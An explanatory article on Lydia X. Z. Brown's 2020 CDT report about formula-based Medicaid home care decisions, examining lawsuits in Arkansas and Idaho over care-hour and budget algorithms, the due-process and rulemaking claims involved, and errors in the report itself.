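# Lydia X. Z. Brown on algorithmic benefits decisions affecting disabled people

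## The 2020 report and how states allot home care

Lydia X. Z. Brown is a lawyer and community organizer who works on disability and automated decisions. In October 2020, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington, D.C. nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology policy, published *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues. The report examines about ten years of lawsuits by Americans who lost public benefits after a state began using a formula or software to work out how much each person should get. It focuses mainly on Medicaid home care, the paid help with daily living that lets disabled people stay out of institutions.

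### Medicaid home care

Medicaid is the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes. The federal government and the states share the cost, and each state runs its own version under federal rules. Besides medical treatment, Medicaid pays for long-term care, which is help with tasks such as bathing, dressing, eating and taking medication. Officials call this help "home- and community-based services" (HCBS), or "home care" for short, when a person gets it outside an institution. *Medicaid Home Care (HCBS) in 2025*, a brief from the health policy organization KFF (Mohamed, Burns and Watts 2026), estimates that 5.1 million people used home care in 2023, while 1.4 million used long-term care in institutions. Most people qualify because they have a disability or are 65 or older. Their income and savings must also be low. In 2025, states could set the income limit no higher than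 $2,901 a month, and savings usually could not exceed $2,000.

Applicants generally must also need as much care as a nursing facility, a hospital or a similar institution provides, according to *Timely Access to Home and Community Based Services* (2025), a presentation from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. So a person who receives home care has usually already shown that the alternative is an institution. If the paid hours drop below what that person needs to eat, wash and change position in bed, relatives have to fill the gap without pay, or the person has to move. Bradley Ledgerwood, an Arkansas man with cerebral palsy, began to consider a nursing facility after the state cut his paid care from 56 hours a week to 32.

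Federal law makes it easier to enter an institution than to leave one. Every state's Medicaid program must cover nursing facilities, while nearly all home care is optional. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), in *Calculated Need*, a study for the research and advocacy group Upturn, describe the result as "institutional bias," in which an eligible person has a right to a nursing facility place but may wait years for home care, or get a home care budget too small to live on. Burns, Wolk and Watts (2025), in *A Look at Waiting Lists for Medicaid Home- and Community-Based Services*, counted more than 600,000 people on waiting or interest lists in 2025, with an average wait of 32 months. That figure overstates how many people have no home care, since some states list people without checking whether they qualify, and most people waiting can get other home care in the meantime.

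States can save money on home care because most of it is optional for them to cover. Much of it runs through "waivers", programs that exempt a state from some Medicaid rules and let it limit enrollment and services. KFF's *States' Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending Ahead of H.R. 1 Effects* found that 37 states cap spending per participant in at least one waiver, 34 limit the quantity of personal care, and 15 planned new ways to contain costs in fiscal year 2026. An allocation formula is one way to apply such limits to individuals.

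### From interview to hours

The process starts with a needs assessment, in which an assessor interviews the person face to face, typically at home, and fills in a form. The assessor may work for a health department, a local agency on aging or a private contractor. Because federal law does not prescribe a form, many are in use. MACPAC's *Functional Assessments for Long-Term Services and Supports* (2016) found at least 124, about three per state on average. The questions cover how much help the person needs with particular activities, and the answers become scores.

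States can use the scores to decide whether a person qualifies for home care and how much care the person gets. Eligibility rules vary by state. A strict state might require that a person depend on others for four daily activities, and a looser one for only two. Most of the lawsuits in the 2020 report concern the amount of care.

A nurse or care coordinator used to read the assessment, consider the person's situation and decide on the hours. An allocation algorithm replaces or constrains that judgment. Brown explained on CDT's podcast that a state can use an algorithm to determine what a person needs or to decide how much to approve. The state chart in the 2020 report describes two common designs. Resource Utilization Groups sort people into tiers with others who have similar abilities and use similar amounts of care. The Supports Intensity Scale, which states use for people with intellectual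 and developmental disabilities, measures how much support a person needs in several areas of life, and each state applies its own rule to convert the result into a funding amount.

A formula can allot too few hours even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose it gives three hours a week for each daily task that a person cannot do alone, so someone with five such tasks gets 15 hours. If one of those tasks is eating, and meals take that person two hours a day, the formula cannot account for the extra time. A nurse could have recorded it and added the hours.

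The result is a number of weekly hours or a yearly budget. The state then sends the person a notice explaining what will change and why, and the person can appeal. States differ considerably in what they will review on appeal. As of September 2020, according to the chart, Colorado would reassess people who challenged their Supports Intensity Scale results within 30 days. Maryland would check whether a child's assessor had followed the standard procedure but would not review the score itself, because it held that scoring takes professional training. Under a rule like Maryland's, a wrong score is still used to set the person's hours if the interview was conducted properly.

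### What the report calls an algorithm

Brown and colleagues define an algorithm broadly, as "a process or series of steps" for answering a question, making a decision or carrying out a task. The definition includes flowcharts and spreadsheet formulas, such as the one Idaho used to set its budgets.

Most of the tools in these lawsuits are fixed formulas, not machine learning. They do not learn from new cases, so the same scores produce the same answer until somebody changes the formula. The report blurs this distinction in one passage, which describes algorithmic tools as "trained to make correlative associations", a phrase that better suits machine learning. It partly fits a formula like Idaho's, whose designers used past records to set its weights, but the weights then stay fixed, and Idaho's became outdated because the state failed to update them.

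In *Rethinking the Loop*, a later CDT guide written with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) use one broad definition for both spreadsheets and learning systems. They acknowledge that some people would treat simple rule-based tools separately, but they group them because they fail in the same ways: programmers mistranslate a rule into code, the input data are wrong or insufficient, and nobody can adjust the result for an unusual case. An automated error also affects far more people than one caseworker's mistake, and its cause is harder to find. The broad definition seems right for home care, because a formula's simplicity doesn't help a person who has lost 24 hours of help a week unless the state lets them see the formula.

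### How Brown and their co-authors made the report

The project began at Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law and Policy, where Brown worked with Alexandra Givens on disability rights and algorithmic fairness. Givens brought the project to CDT after becoming its chief executive. Brown also joined CDT, as policy counsel in what the Social Science Research Council's short biography *Lydia Brown* calls the Privacy and Data Project. Brown is the first of the report's five named authors, with Michelle Richardson, Ridhi Shetty, Andrew Crawford and Timothy Hoagland.

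In January 2020 the project held a symposium at Georgetown Law. Ledgerwood and his parents came from Arkansas, as did Kevin De Liban, then director of advocacy at Legal Aid of Arkansas and later a co-author of *Rethinking the Loop*. Ritchie Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho attended too. Most of the other attendees were researchers and disability advocates. The team also interviewed lawyers and plaintiffs from the cases and read the court papers.

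These sources document well how the tools failed and how the cuts affected people, but they are weaker evidence of how common failure is. People sue when something has gone wrong, and the interviews were with those who sued and their lawyers, not with the officials who ran the programs. A larger study by Gules-Guctas, *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, has the same limit because it covers only disputes that reached a court. Gules-Guctas analyzed 71 court dockets and traced the errors to flawed data, design choices and the inherent limits of the systems.

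The state-by-state chart at the back of the report covers more than the lawsuits. It describes tools in use as of September 2020 that the team had confirmed or suspected to involve algorithms. For six states, the team could not tell whether algorithms were involved. The chart also mixes home care tools with systems that check incomes for food aid, flag unemployment fraud or, in New York City, match children to schools. It shows that such tools were in use nearly everywhere, but readers cannot use it to count the states that set home care hours by formula.

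### The thesis

Brown and colleagues tell states to treat adopting one of these tools as a policy decision, not a simple purchase. Whoever picks the questions and the weights decides how much care thousands of people get. A legislature would have to act in public to cut everyone's hours by a fifth, but an agency that adopts a formula with the same effect may do nothing more public than sign a contract.

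Their second contention is that a tool can hide a budget cut. States usually say they want consistency, efficiency or less fraud, but the report argues that these reasons sometimes cover a wish to spend less. Its example is Indiana, where the welfare agency presented automation as a way to fight fraud and waste while the governor openly wanted far fewer people on welfare. That is decent evidence about Indiana, but it concerns welfare eligibility and does not prove a hidden motive in any home care case.

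Osman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on claims about motives. They compared the home care eligibility algorithms of Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, D.C., and found that the algorithms considered different questions and weighted them differently, so a person could qualify in one place but not another. If the algorithms simply measured need, their results would not differ this way. The study focuses on eligibility and less on hours of care, but it strongly supports the claim that these formulas contain policy choices.

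The third and most radical part of the thesis is that some uses may be so dangerous that no regulation could make them acceptable, and that advocates might do better to prevent their adoption. The report does not identify these uses. Osman and colleagues go further, holding that there are no "good" automated tools for deciding on home care. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban do not rule out such tools, but they want an agency to ask first whether an algorithm belongs in the decision at all and, if it does, to keep people with real power over it.

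One argument for formulas is that two nurses can assess the same person and award different hours, and a nurse can be prejudiced. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban grant that human judgment can introduce bias, but argue that removing it is not a solution because no automated system can anticipate every circumstance. The 2020 report does not test whether nurses or formulas allot hours more accurately. In *Building A Disability-Inclusive AI Ecosystem*, a report from CDT and the American Association of People with Disabilities, Aboulafia and Claypool (2025) call many of the benefits that agencies claim for such tools "largely unsubstantiated".

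### Brown's own view

Brown raised a more general objection of their own in an interview (*Disability Justice and Tech*, 2022). They argued that an algorithm measures a person against a presumed norm and that disabled people by definition fall outside it. Brown was talking about hiring software, such as programs that analyze an applicant's recorded video answers, and the argument fits that setting best because a home care formula mostly compares disabled people with one another. A version of it still applies to home care, since a formula based on the average needs of people with the same diagnosis will allot too little care to anyone whose needs are well above that average.

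In the same interview, Brown distinguished disability rights from disability justice, which outsiders often confuse. Disability rights uses law and policy to change the conditions in which disabled people live, while disability justice seeks deeper social and cultural change and is led by the people whom injustice hits hardest. By that distinction, a report about lawsuits belongs mainly to disability rights. But the report also reflects disability justice when it insists that disabled people should help shape these systems, and perhaps when it rejects some tools outright. Brown told the interviewer that asking whether a technology of policing and prisons is "fair" to disabled people is the wrong question, because Brown wants to end the system that uses it.

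### The legal ground

The lawsuits rely mainly on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 United States Supreme Court decision about welfare payments. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away a person's property without due process, meaning fair procedure, and the Court applied this to benefits that people need for food, housing and medical care. Before ending such a benefit, the government must give timely notice that details its reasons and hold a hearing at which the recipient can present evidence and confront adverse witnesses. The hearing must come first because an eligible person who loses the benefit while waiting for one may have nothing to live on. Later courts applied the same rule to reductions, so it also covers a cut from 56 hours of home care to 32.

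The Court in *Goldberg* had human decisions in mind. People can ask a caseworker for a reason, but the reason for a formula's result is in its scores and weights, and the ruling does not settle how much of that information a notice must disclose.

Brown and colleagues sort the plaintiffs' arguments into four claims:

- Due process. A state violates it by cutting care without an adequate notice or a fair hearing, by using a tool so unreliable that its results are arbitrary, or by withholding ascertainable standards, the written criteria that let a person check how the state reached its decision.
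- Rulemaking. A formula that changes how a state awards benefits is a new rule, so the agency must first publish it and take public comments.
- The integration mandate. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires states to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs, and a cut that puts someone at serious risk of an institution may violate it.
- Access despite proprietary claims. A vendor's copyright or trade secret should not keep people from the information they need to understand and contest a decision about their own care.

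On the podcast, Brown counted only the first three as legal theories. The fourth is more an answer to a defense than a ground for suing, and plaintiffs may need it before they can prove any of the others.

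## Arkansas: care hours set by formula instead of by nurses

Until the end of 2015, nurses decided how many hours of home care people in Arkansas received. The state's Department of Human Services (DHS) had used a computerized needs assessment called ArPath since 2013, but only to decide who qualified. In January 2016, DHS merged its program for older people and its program for younger disabled adults into one called ARChoices, and began setting the hours with an allocation algorithm, the Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) system.

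### How the groups set the hours

An assessor still visited, asked questions and typed in the answers. The software used the answers and the person's diagnoses to assign the person to a group, which determined their weekly hours. Nurses could no longer adjust the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and lived alone, had received eight hours of help a day for years when an assessor told her in 2016 that she would get about four. When Dobbs protested, the assessor replied that this was what the computer showed, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

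Under the old programs, nurses could award up to 48 hours a week to older people and 56 to younger ones, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). RUGs limited most people to fewer than 40 hours, and only those who met special criteria, such as breathing with a machine, could get more. *Judge: End care-hours setup* (Davis, 2018) cites figures from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the plaintiffs' law firm, for the people assessed by November 2016. One person had qualified for the maximum of 81 hours and 158 people for 46, while everyone else got 37 or fewer. A person who just missed the special criteria therefore received at least nine hours a week less than one who just met them.

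In the same figures, 47% of people assessed under RUGs by May 2016 lost hours, 43% gained hours and 10% saw no change. The figures do not include the total hours awarded, so they do not show whether the state saved money. But some of the people who needed the most help lost hours. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, describes cuts of 20% to 50% for people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis.

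Some of those losses were mistakes. The news outlet The Markup (2020) reported that, during the litigation, advocates discovered the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. These people were a small share of the roughly 4,000 who faced cuts. Most of the others apparently lost hours because the formula worked as its designers intended.

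### The 43% figure

Bradley Ledgerwood, whose parents are his paid caregivers, faced a cut from 56 hours of care a week to 32. That 43% loss matches the average the plaintiffs alleged in their state lawsuit, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

Brown and colleagues present 43% as the average reduction that the new system caused in Arkansas. That goes too far, because the number comes from an allegation about seven people who sued, and many others gained hours. They also illustrate it incorrectly, with a person whose care drops from eight hours a day to 5.5, which is a cut of 31%. A 43% cut would leave about 4.6 hours, so the example understates what Ledgerwood stood to lose.

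### The state's defense

The Arkansas Department of Human Services defended RUGs as an "objective tool", in contrast to nurses' varying judgments. It also argued that it had no alternative, saying that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with such a tool.

CMS official George Failla supported that position in a June 2018 email that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted, writing that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the cases, replied that no federal regulation required an algorithm and that Arkansas had combined an electronic assessment with nurses' discretion before 2016. He also complained that Failla was answering a "very short and slanted" letter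 from the state.

The two positions are compatible because Failla was describing what CMS had approved for this program and would approve in future, while De Liban was describing what the regulations required of states in general. The department had reason to worry, since federal money covered about 70% of the program and CMS could withhold it. But states write their own waiver applications, so the department was at least partly responsible for the commitment that limited it.

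### The federal case: what a notice must contain

Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, sued the director of DHS in federal court in May 2016, alleging violations of due process, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS* (2016). In July, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas dismissed Ledgerwood for lack of standing, meaning that he had no injury at the time that the court could remedy (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016). The case became *Jacobs v. Gillespie*. The judge ordered the department not to cut Jacobs's care before trial, but refused to stop it from using the assessment tool or running the program as before.

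After a three-day trial that October, the District Court ruled partly for each side. It sided with Jacobs on notice, requiring the department's letters to be "as specific as reasonably practicable" about the reasons for a cut and to refer, where applicable, to the person's assessment, their group and the algorithm. An Idaho court that year required less and let the state leave its budget tool out of the letters.

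The department won on the issue of ascertainable standards. It had given the algorithm to Jacobs's lawyers during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and the judge held that this was enough. Brown and colleagues recount from the transcript that the department did not have to explain in writing how the algorithm worked in general, because each recipient was supposed to get individual reasons.

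People who have not sued will find this part of the ruling hard to defend, since only litigants get discovery. A woman may learn from a letter that her answers put her in a 32-hour group, but she cannot see how close she came to the next group or which answer would have moved her there. One point can matter a great deal. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *When a Wildly Irrational Algorithm Makes Crucial Healthcare Decisions*, De Liban gave the example of a point for a recent fever or an open pressure sore.

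### The state case: a rule adopted without telling the public

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six other recipients sued again, this time in an Arkansas court and on different legal grounds. They argued that the department had broken the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to publish a proposed rule at least 30 days ahead and let the public comment. This argument did not require them to prove that the formula was inaccurate.

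Judge Wendell Griffen issued a temporary order in February that barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs or cutting their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in November 2017. The justices agreed that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm, were likely to win, and did not have to go through the department's own appeals first.

That ruling protected seven people. The protection did not extend to the whole state until May 14, 2018, when Griffen issued an injunction barring the department from using RUGs until it had properly adopted a rule. The department had not mentioned the new way of setting hours in its original public notice and had promised participants "the same services" in a letter, as Davis recounted in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The 2020 report conflates the two rulings, citing the 2017 decision for the ban on the tool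 and crediting it with saving the benefits of thousands, but the department kept applying RUGs to everyone except the plaintiffs for six months after that decision.

Brown and colleagues base the rulemaking claim on a 2008 argument by law professor Danielle Citron. An agency makes a rule when it "articulates general policy that prospectively affects a large number of individuals". Software that awards benefits applies a general policy to everyone whose data it processes. An agency that changes this policy by changing the code therefore makes a new rule, even if it does so "covertly through programming".

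The argument does not cover every edit to a program. Correcting the diabetes error would have restored the existing policy, and a month of public comment would only have delayed the correction. Changes that an agency can call maintenance are harder to judge. Giving one question more weight, for example, could move thousands of people into different groups. Arkansas was an easier case than the one Citron described. The department had issued a rule for ARChoices but left out the part that mattered most, so Griffen only had to find the public notice inadequate. An agency that reprograms a tool without issuing any rule could still argue that the ruling does not apply.

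### The emergency rule and the backlog

Within days of the injunction, the department obtained an emergency rule from the Legislative Council, a panel of lawmakers that acts between sessions. Arkansas agencies can issue emergency rules without public notice if there is "imminent peril" to health, safety or welfare, or if they must comply with federal law. These rules can last up to 120 days. The department argued that the injunction had created the emergency by leaving it with no approved way to assess anyone.

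Griffen suspended the emergency rule on May 21. Two days later he held the department in contempt for defying his order and called the situation "a manufactured emergency". He pointed out that officials had not testified that they asked CMS whether another method was allowed. Failla's email, which would have helped them, came about three weeks later.

The department then stopped enrolling people and reassessing those already in the program. In mid-June, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 participants were overdue for their yearly assessments. By the time the halt ended, the backlog had grown to almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue assessments, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The injunction protected current recipients from further cuts, but it also left new applicants without care.

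Responsibility for that is shared. De Liban thought the department could simply have let nurses decide again, but after Failla's email it had good reason to think it could not. But the department also prolonged the halt by shelving its planned permanent rule, blaming Griffen's remarks at the contempt hearing. It later restarted the process, took comments and held five public hearings around the state. Griffen lifted the ban on October 8, 2018.

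In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding 5–2. Griffen had told the department not to use the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule. The majority held that an emergency rule satisfied that order and that Griffen's doubts about the emergency were no basis for contempt. Chief Justice Dan Kemp, dissenting, wrote that the department had offered no evidence of an emergency and appeared to have got around the order "by running to the legislature". The 2020 report mentions the contempt sanctions but not the reversal, which came 18 months before its publication. The omission makes the plaintiffs' position look stronger than it was. After this decision, an Arkansas agency that loses a rulemaking case can try an emergency rule with less fear of punishment, and the plaintiffs have to go back to court to challenge it.

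### What the rulemaking claim won

The plaintiffs' claim was about missing public notice, so the department could remedy it by giving notice. It did, and RUGs was lawful again less than five months after the injunction. Griffen never had to decide whether 32 hours was enough for Ledgerwood, and the plaintiffs would have had no such claim against a state that published an equally harsh formula from the start.

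The lawsuit gained time and forced the department to describe its formula in public and listen to the people who depended on it. That seems to have mattered more than the ruling. Brown and colleagues credit public pressure for changes to the tool during the comment period, and later for the legislature's decision to make the department abandon it. In December 2018 the Legislative Council approved rules for a different method.

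### The successor system

The replacement, Arkansas Independent Assessment (ARIA), began on January 1, 2019. The 2020 report describes the state as abandoning the algorithm-driven system "entirely" and then, more accurately, as relying on algorithms less. *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), an order of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, gives the plaintiffs' description of the process. A nurse from Optum, a private contractor, asks the questions. An algorithm sorts the answers into tiers that determine whether the person qualifies, and a DHS nurse then writes a care plan that includes the hours of care.

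People could lose their place in the program under ARIA, whereas under RUGs they had mostly feared losing hours. By April 2019 Legal Aid had heard from about 30 people whom the state had dropped, some because their needs were not extensive enough and others because their needs were too extensive. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* claims that the new system found 30% of participants ineligible, but gives no source. In a program of about 8,800 people, that would be more than 2,600, while the plaintiffs in *Elder* counted 497 ARChoices appeals of all kinds in 2019. The 30% figure is one side's estimate, though it could be right, since many people never appeal.

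The best-documented failure of the new system was that people lost care after appealing the decision. A person who appeals within ten days of the notice has a right to keep their care until the hearing. Ginger Elder, who received about 30 hours a week, appealed on March 13, 2019. The department ended her care on March 25, and she went without it for two months. Jacquelyn Dearmore's care dropped from 143 hours a month to 103, and Benjamin Taylor's from 137 to about 87, although both had appealed and asked to keep their services.

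According to their complaint, the department's computers cut benefits by the tenth day unless staff in several offices entered information by hand. That took at least three working days, and for almost two years the division that ran the program had nobody assigned to check whether appeals had arrived in time. The default setting in an ordinary records system, rather than a formula for hours, had the same effect as a policy that appeals do not stop cuts, which is close to what Citron warned about.

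Dearmore also alleged that her notice did not identify any reduction or give a reason for one. If so, the department was falling well short of the *Jacobs* standard three years after losing that case.

The plaintiffs sued officials personally because a state is generally immune from paying damages. In December 2022 a federal appeals court let the case proceed. According to Midpage's digest of the decision, *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022), the judges considered the right to a specific notice clearly established, so officials could not avoid the claim by arguing that the law was uncertain. The court was ruling on allegations and did not decide whether they were true. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, with $120,000 going to each plaintiff and $100,000 to Legal Aid, as Albarado (2023) reported in *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS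 officials*.

The settlement, which left ARIA in place, also covered the roughly 11,000 other people in ARChoices. The department agreed to fix its appeal procedures, train staff, change its notices and allow more time to appeal without losing care, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). It must also report to Legal Aid regularly and meet with it every quarter. Legal Aid had warned the department about cuts during appeals at least 18 times before the lawsuit, so the reporting requirement may prove the most useful term.

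Arkansas has since moved back toward nurse assessments for a smaller benefit, the Medicaid "personal care" offered outside ARChoices. The state caps this care at 64 hours a month for adults. In its June 2026 *Notice of Rule Making*, the Arkansas Department of Human Services proposed to drop ARIA for this benefit from September 1. Optum would check a person's diagnosis against claims records, and a nurse working for the care provider would assess the person's needs face to face. The department reasoned that federal rules do not require a standardized tool for this kind of care.

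It proposed to keep ARIA for ARChoices and to add the assessment steps to the ARChoices manual, acknowledging that they were "already in practice" but missing from the manual. In an earlier version, *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (2025), the Arkansas Department of Human Services promised to include the "tier logic", the rules that turn answers into a tier. Jacobs had failed in court to win a general written explanation of RUGs. If the department adopts the new sections in that form, ARChoices recipients will be able to look up how ARIA sorts them, more than seven years after the state began using it.

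## Idaho: a budget formula built on faulty data

The Arkansas rulemaking case did not test whether that state's formula was accurate. In Idaho, the plaintiffs looked into how the state had built its formula, and a federal judge found the formula so unreliable that using it violated due process.

In July 2011 Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare sent adults with developmental disabilities letters setting their yearly home care budgets, many of which had shrunk. Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy and works for an engineering firm, had $52,000 a year in 2007 and $28,000 by 2012, according to Brown and colleagues. The department called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho's page on the lawsuit that followed, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The suit became a class action for about 4,000 people. Judge B. Lynn Winmill halted the cuts during the case, which restored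 about $30 million a year in care, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

Winmill issued his main ruling in March 2016. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the budget tool in enough detail to trace how it set a person's budget.

### From answers to dollars

Idaho's assessors filled in a six-page form by hand and then typed the answers into software that assigned a dollar amount to each one. The question about toileting had four choices, from "independent" to "total support", and the software allowed more money for total support than for assistance.

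The calculation began with a sum called the "constant". For K.C., one of the plaintiffs, the constant in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation:

$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 + $8,881.87 = $30,167.94

K.C.'s other answers then raised or lowered the figure. Once the software had produced a final budget, she had to plan a year of care within it. If she appealed, a hearing officer who thought the plan inadequate could send it back to the department for another review but could not raise the budget.

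### The records behind the prices

The department calculated its prices by running old assessments and payment records through statistical software. It started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the state's systems, and 243 had obviously incomplete payment totals. One record listed a participant's budget as $24 million.

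The department eventually loaded 998 records, but the software could use only 733 of them. Nobody at the department asked why at the time. A later analysis showed that the rest lacked essential assessment answers.

So the tool was based on 21% of the records the department had started with, and the other 79% went unused. Winmill wrote that 66% of the original sample went unused, but that figure fits only if the count begins after the first 1,300 records were removed.

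The department replied that the final sample was still statistically significant. Winmill answered that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. He also had more direct evidence from the department's own analyst, Derrick Snow, who had found far too few records from the region around Caldwell and attributed this to a change in record-keeping there. A sample of 733 could have been adequate for a program of about 3,600 people if the records had survived at random, but adding more records would not have fixed the problem if that region was still underrepresented.

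The department's staff expected the tool to set some budgets too low. Jean Christensen, a program manager, estimated that about 15% of participants had budgets that "may need to be enhanced", and Snow estimated that up to 10% had inadequate budgets. Winmill concluded, more firmly than either of them, that the tool would give 10% to 15% of participants too little. That would be roughly 360 to 540 people in a program of that size.

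The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill replied that an average can look adequate while hundreds of people get too little. The department's argument is also weak because participants had to keep their plans within their budgets, so average spending would tend to be below the average budget even if many budgets were too small.

Until the department abolished the process, participants could ask for a "reconsideration", in which a person reviewed the tool's figure. Those reviews raised 62% of the budgets they covered, which suggests that human review was catching a lot of mistakes. The share of all budgets that were too low may have been smaller, since people with a good reason to complain were probably the most likely to ask for a review.

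The department also knew that it needed to recalculate the tool's prices every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. Christensen testified that the department had always meant to test the tool but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began. The legal advice explains some of the neglect, but it also meant that participants kept receiving budgets from an untested formula because some of them had challenged it.

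The plaintiffs learned all this through years of litigation and would not have found it in a budget letter. Winmill awarded their lawyers $400,234.26 in fees, noting that understanding the tool had been crucial to the arguments they won.

### How much procedure is due

*Goldberg* entitles people to notice and a hearing before a cut, but it leaves open how much help or information a fair hearing requires. For that, Winmill turned to *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision that tells courts to weigh:

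- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the current procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

Under this approach, Winmill held that the tool's unreliability, a result of the bad data, was itself a due process violation because the tool took benefits away arbitrarily. The unreliability also strengthened the case for a good appeal process, because it made wrong decisions more likely.

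The appeal process was poor. Under a 2011 state law, the department could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined those words, so Christensen relied on her own judgment. People who lost this review didn't learn why, and they had no ascertainable standards for checking the decision or preparing a better case. Winmill saw a high risk of error and thought that writing a definition would cost little and might even save money by shortening hearings.

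Many participants also had nobody to help them. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, testified that gathering documents and finding witnesses for an appeal took hours, and that the hearing usually lasted two to four hours. Most of her clients could not read the notice. About 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and 859 people had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. Winmill described those 859 people as 21% of participants without a guardian, but that percentage is correct only as a share of all participants.

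The department said participants could turn to their planning teams for help with appeals, but it did not specifically pay team members for that work. In 2009, it had deleted a rule that covered a coordinator's advocacy. When a lawyer asked what the department did if a person had no family and their coordinator would not volunteer, Christensen answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

Winmill ruled that the department could not review an appeal or confirm a cut until someone competent had committed to helping the participant, and that it could not simply hope for a volunteer.

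### The copyrighted booklet

The tool relied on the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised (SIB-R), an assessment owned by a commercial publisher. Its booklet was about 20 pages long. The assessor rated how well a person could do tasks such as copying a circle or asking for food, recorded any harmful behavior, then transferred the scores by hand to three worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a person's budget by thousands of dollars.

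Participants could look at questions and answers from the booklet but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing, so a person who thought the assessor had made an addition error had no way to prove it. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, claimed the booklet was proprietary, arguing that copying would cost it money and let people rehearse their answers.

Winmill applied *Mathews* again and found that the risk of a wrong cut outweighed the publisher's possible loss. He thought the department could protect the copyright by releasing only the scoring pages and worksheets that a person needed, or by using a protective order, which limits what people may do with confidential material in a case.

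Brown and colleagues object that protective orders help only people who are already suing. Discovery had the same limit in Arkansas. Idaho's settlement largely avoided the problem by letting participants get copies of their own completed booklets without first going to court, if they signed a form that warned them about copyright.

The parties also agreed on a judgment that gave participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget formulas.

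### What Winmill ordered

Winmill gave the department 90 days to file four plans:

- to let participants see every part of the SIB-R they needed to challenge a cut, and use it on appeal;
- to secure a commitment from a suitable representative for each participant before reviewing an appeal or confirming a cut;
- to define "health and safety" and the documents that would prove it;
- to improve the budget tool and test it regularly.

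He also rejected the department's third draft of its budget notice. An assessor could tick a box to show that they had "observed or verified" a change in someone's abilities without explaining how. If the information came from another person or a document, the participant would not know what to dispute.

In their 2020 report, Brown and colleagues wrongly place Winmill's findings "at trial". He ruled on summary judgment, a procedure for deciding issues without a trial when the material facts are not in dispute. The experts still disagreed about how to repair the tool, so he told the two sides to work out a plan together rather than banning it. The report also attributes to him the phrase "high likelihood of human error", which is not in the decision, although he did call the potential for errors "obvious".

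Brown and colleagues make a more important mistake when they write that the judge recognized a right to have the state pay for an advocate to help with appeals. Winmill allowed the helper to be a relative or volunteer, provided they were competent and had committed to the job. He thought paid help might turn out to be the only workable option, but he left the department free to propose something else.

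The department later agreed to pay for help with budget appeals. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, Medicaid pays and trains support brokers and service coordinators to provide it. The report therefore describes roughly what Idaho participants eventually received, but a lawyer in another state could not cite this decision as requiring paid help.

### West Virginia's secret formula

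In *Michael T.*, a federal case in West Virginia, the problem was secrecy more than bad data. The state would not reveal which factors its home care formula used, how it weighted them or how it calculated a budget. According to Brown and colleagues, the court held in 2016 that people needed enough information to evaluate how their budgets were set, but it did not find the budgets themselves unlawful.

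The state then introduced a new method, which the court accepted in 2018. The state's notices had to include "a short, clear explanation for how the budget was calculated", but they did not have to mention the new tool. People could report errors before they had to appeal.

This is easier for a state to satisfy than the Idaho ruling. A state could publish a formula built on 733 badly chosen records, explain each result clearly and still give hundreds of people too little. Publishing the formula would help those people find the flaw, but someone would still have to test it and show that its results were arbitrary.

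### Still no new tool

The parties settled, so Winmill never had to impose a fix, and he approved their agreement in January 2017. The department promised to replace the budget tool and aimed to finish in two years. Until then, participants could keep the highest budget they had received since July 1, 2011. Winmill's earlier ruling had left individual claims under the integration mandate undecided.

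The department missed the two-year goal and was still not finished in January 2020, when the agreement allowed the plaintiffs to ask for a deadline. Winmill set a deadline of June 2022, and the department missed that too.

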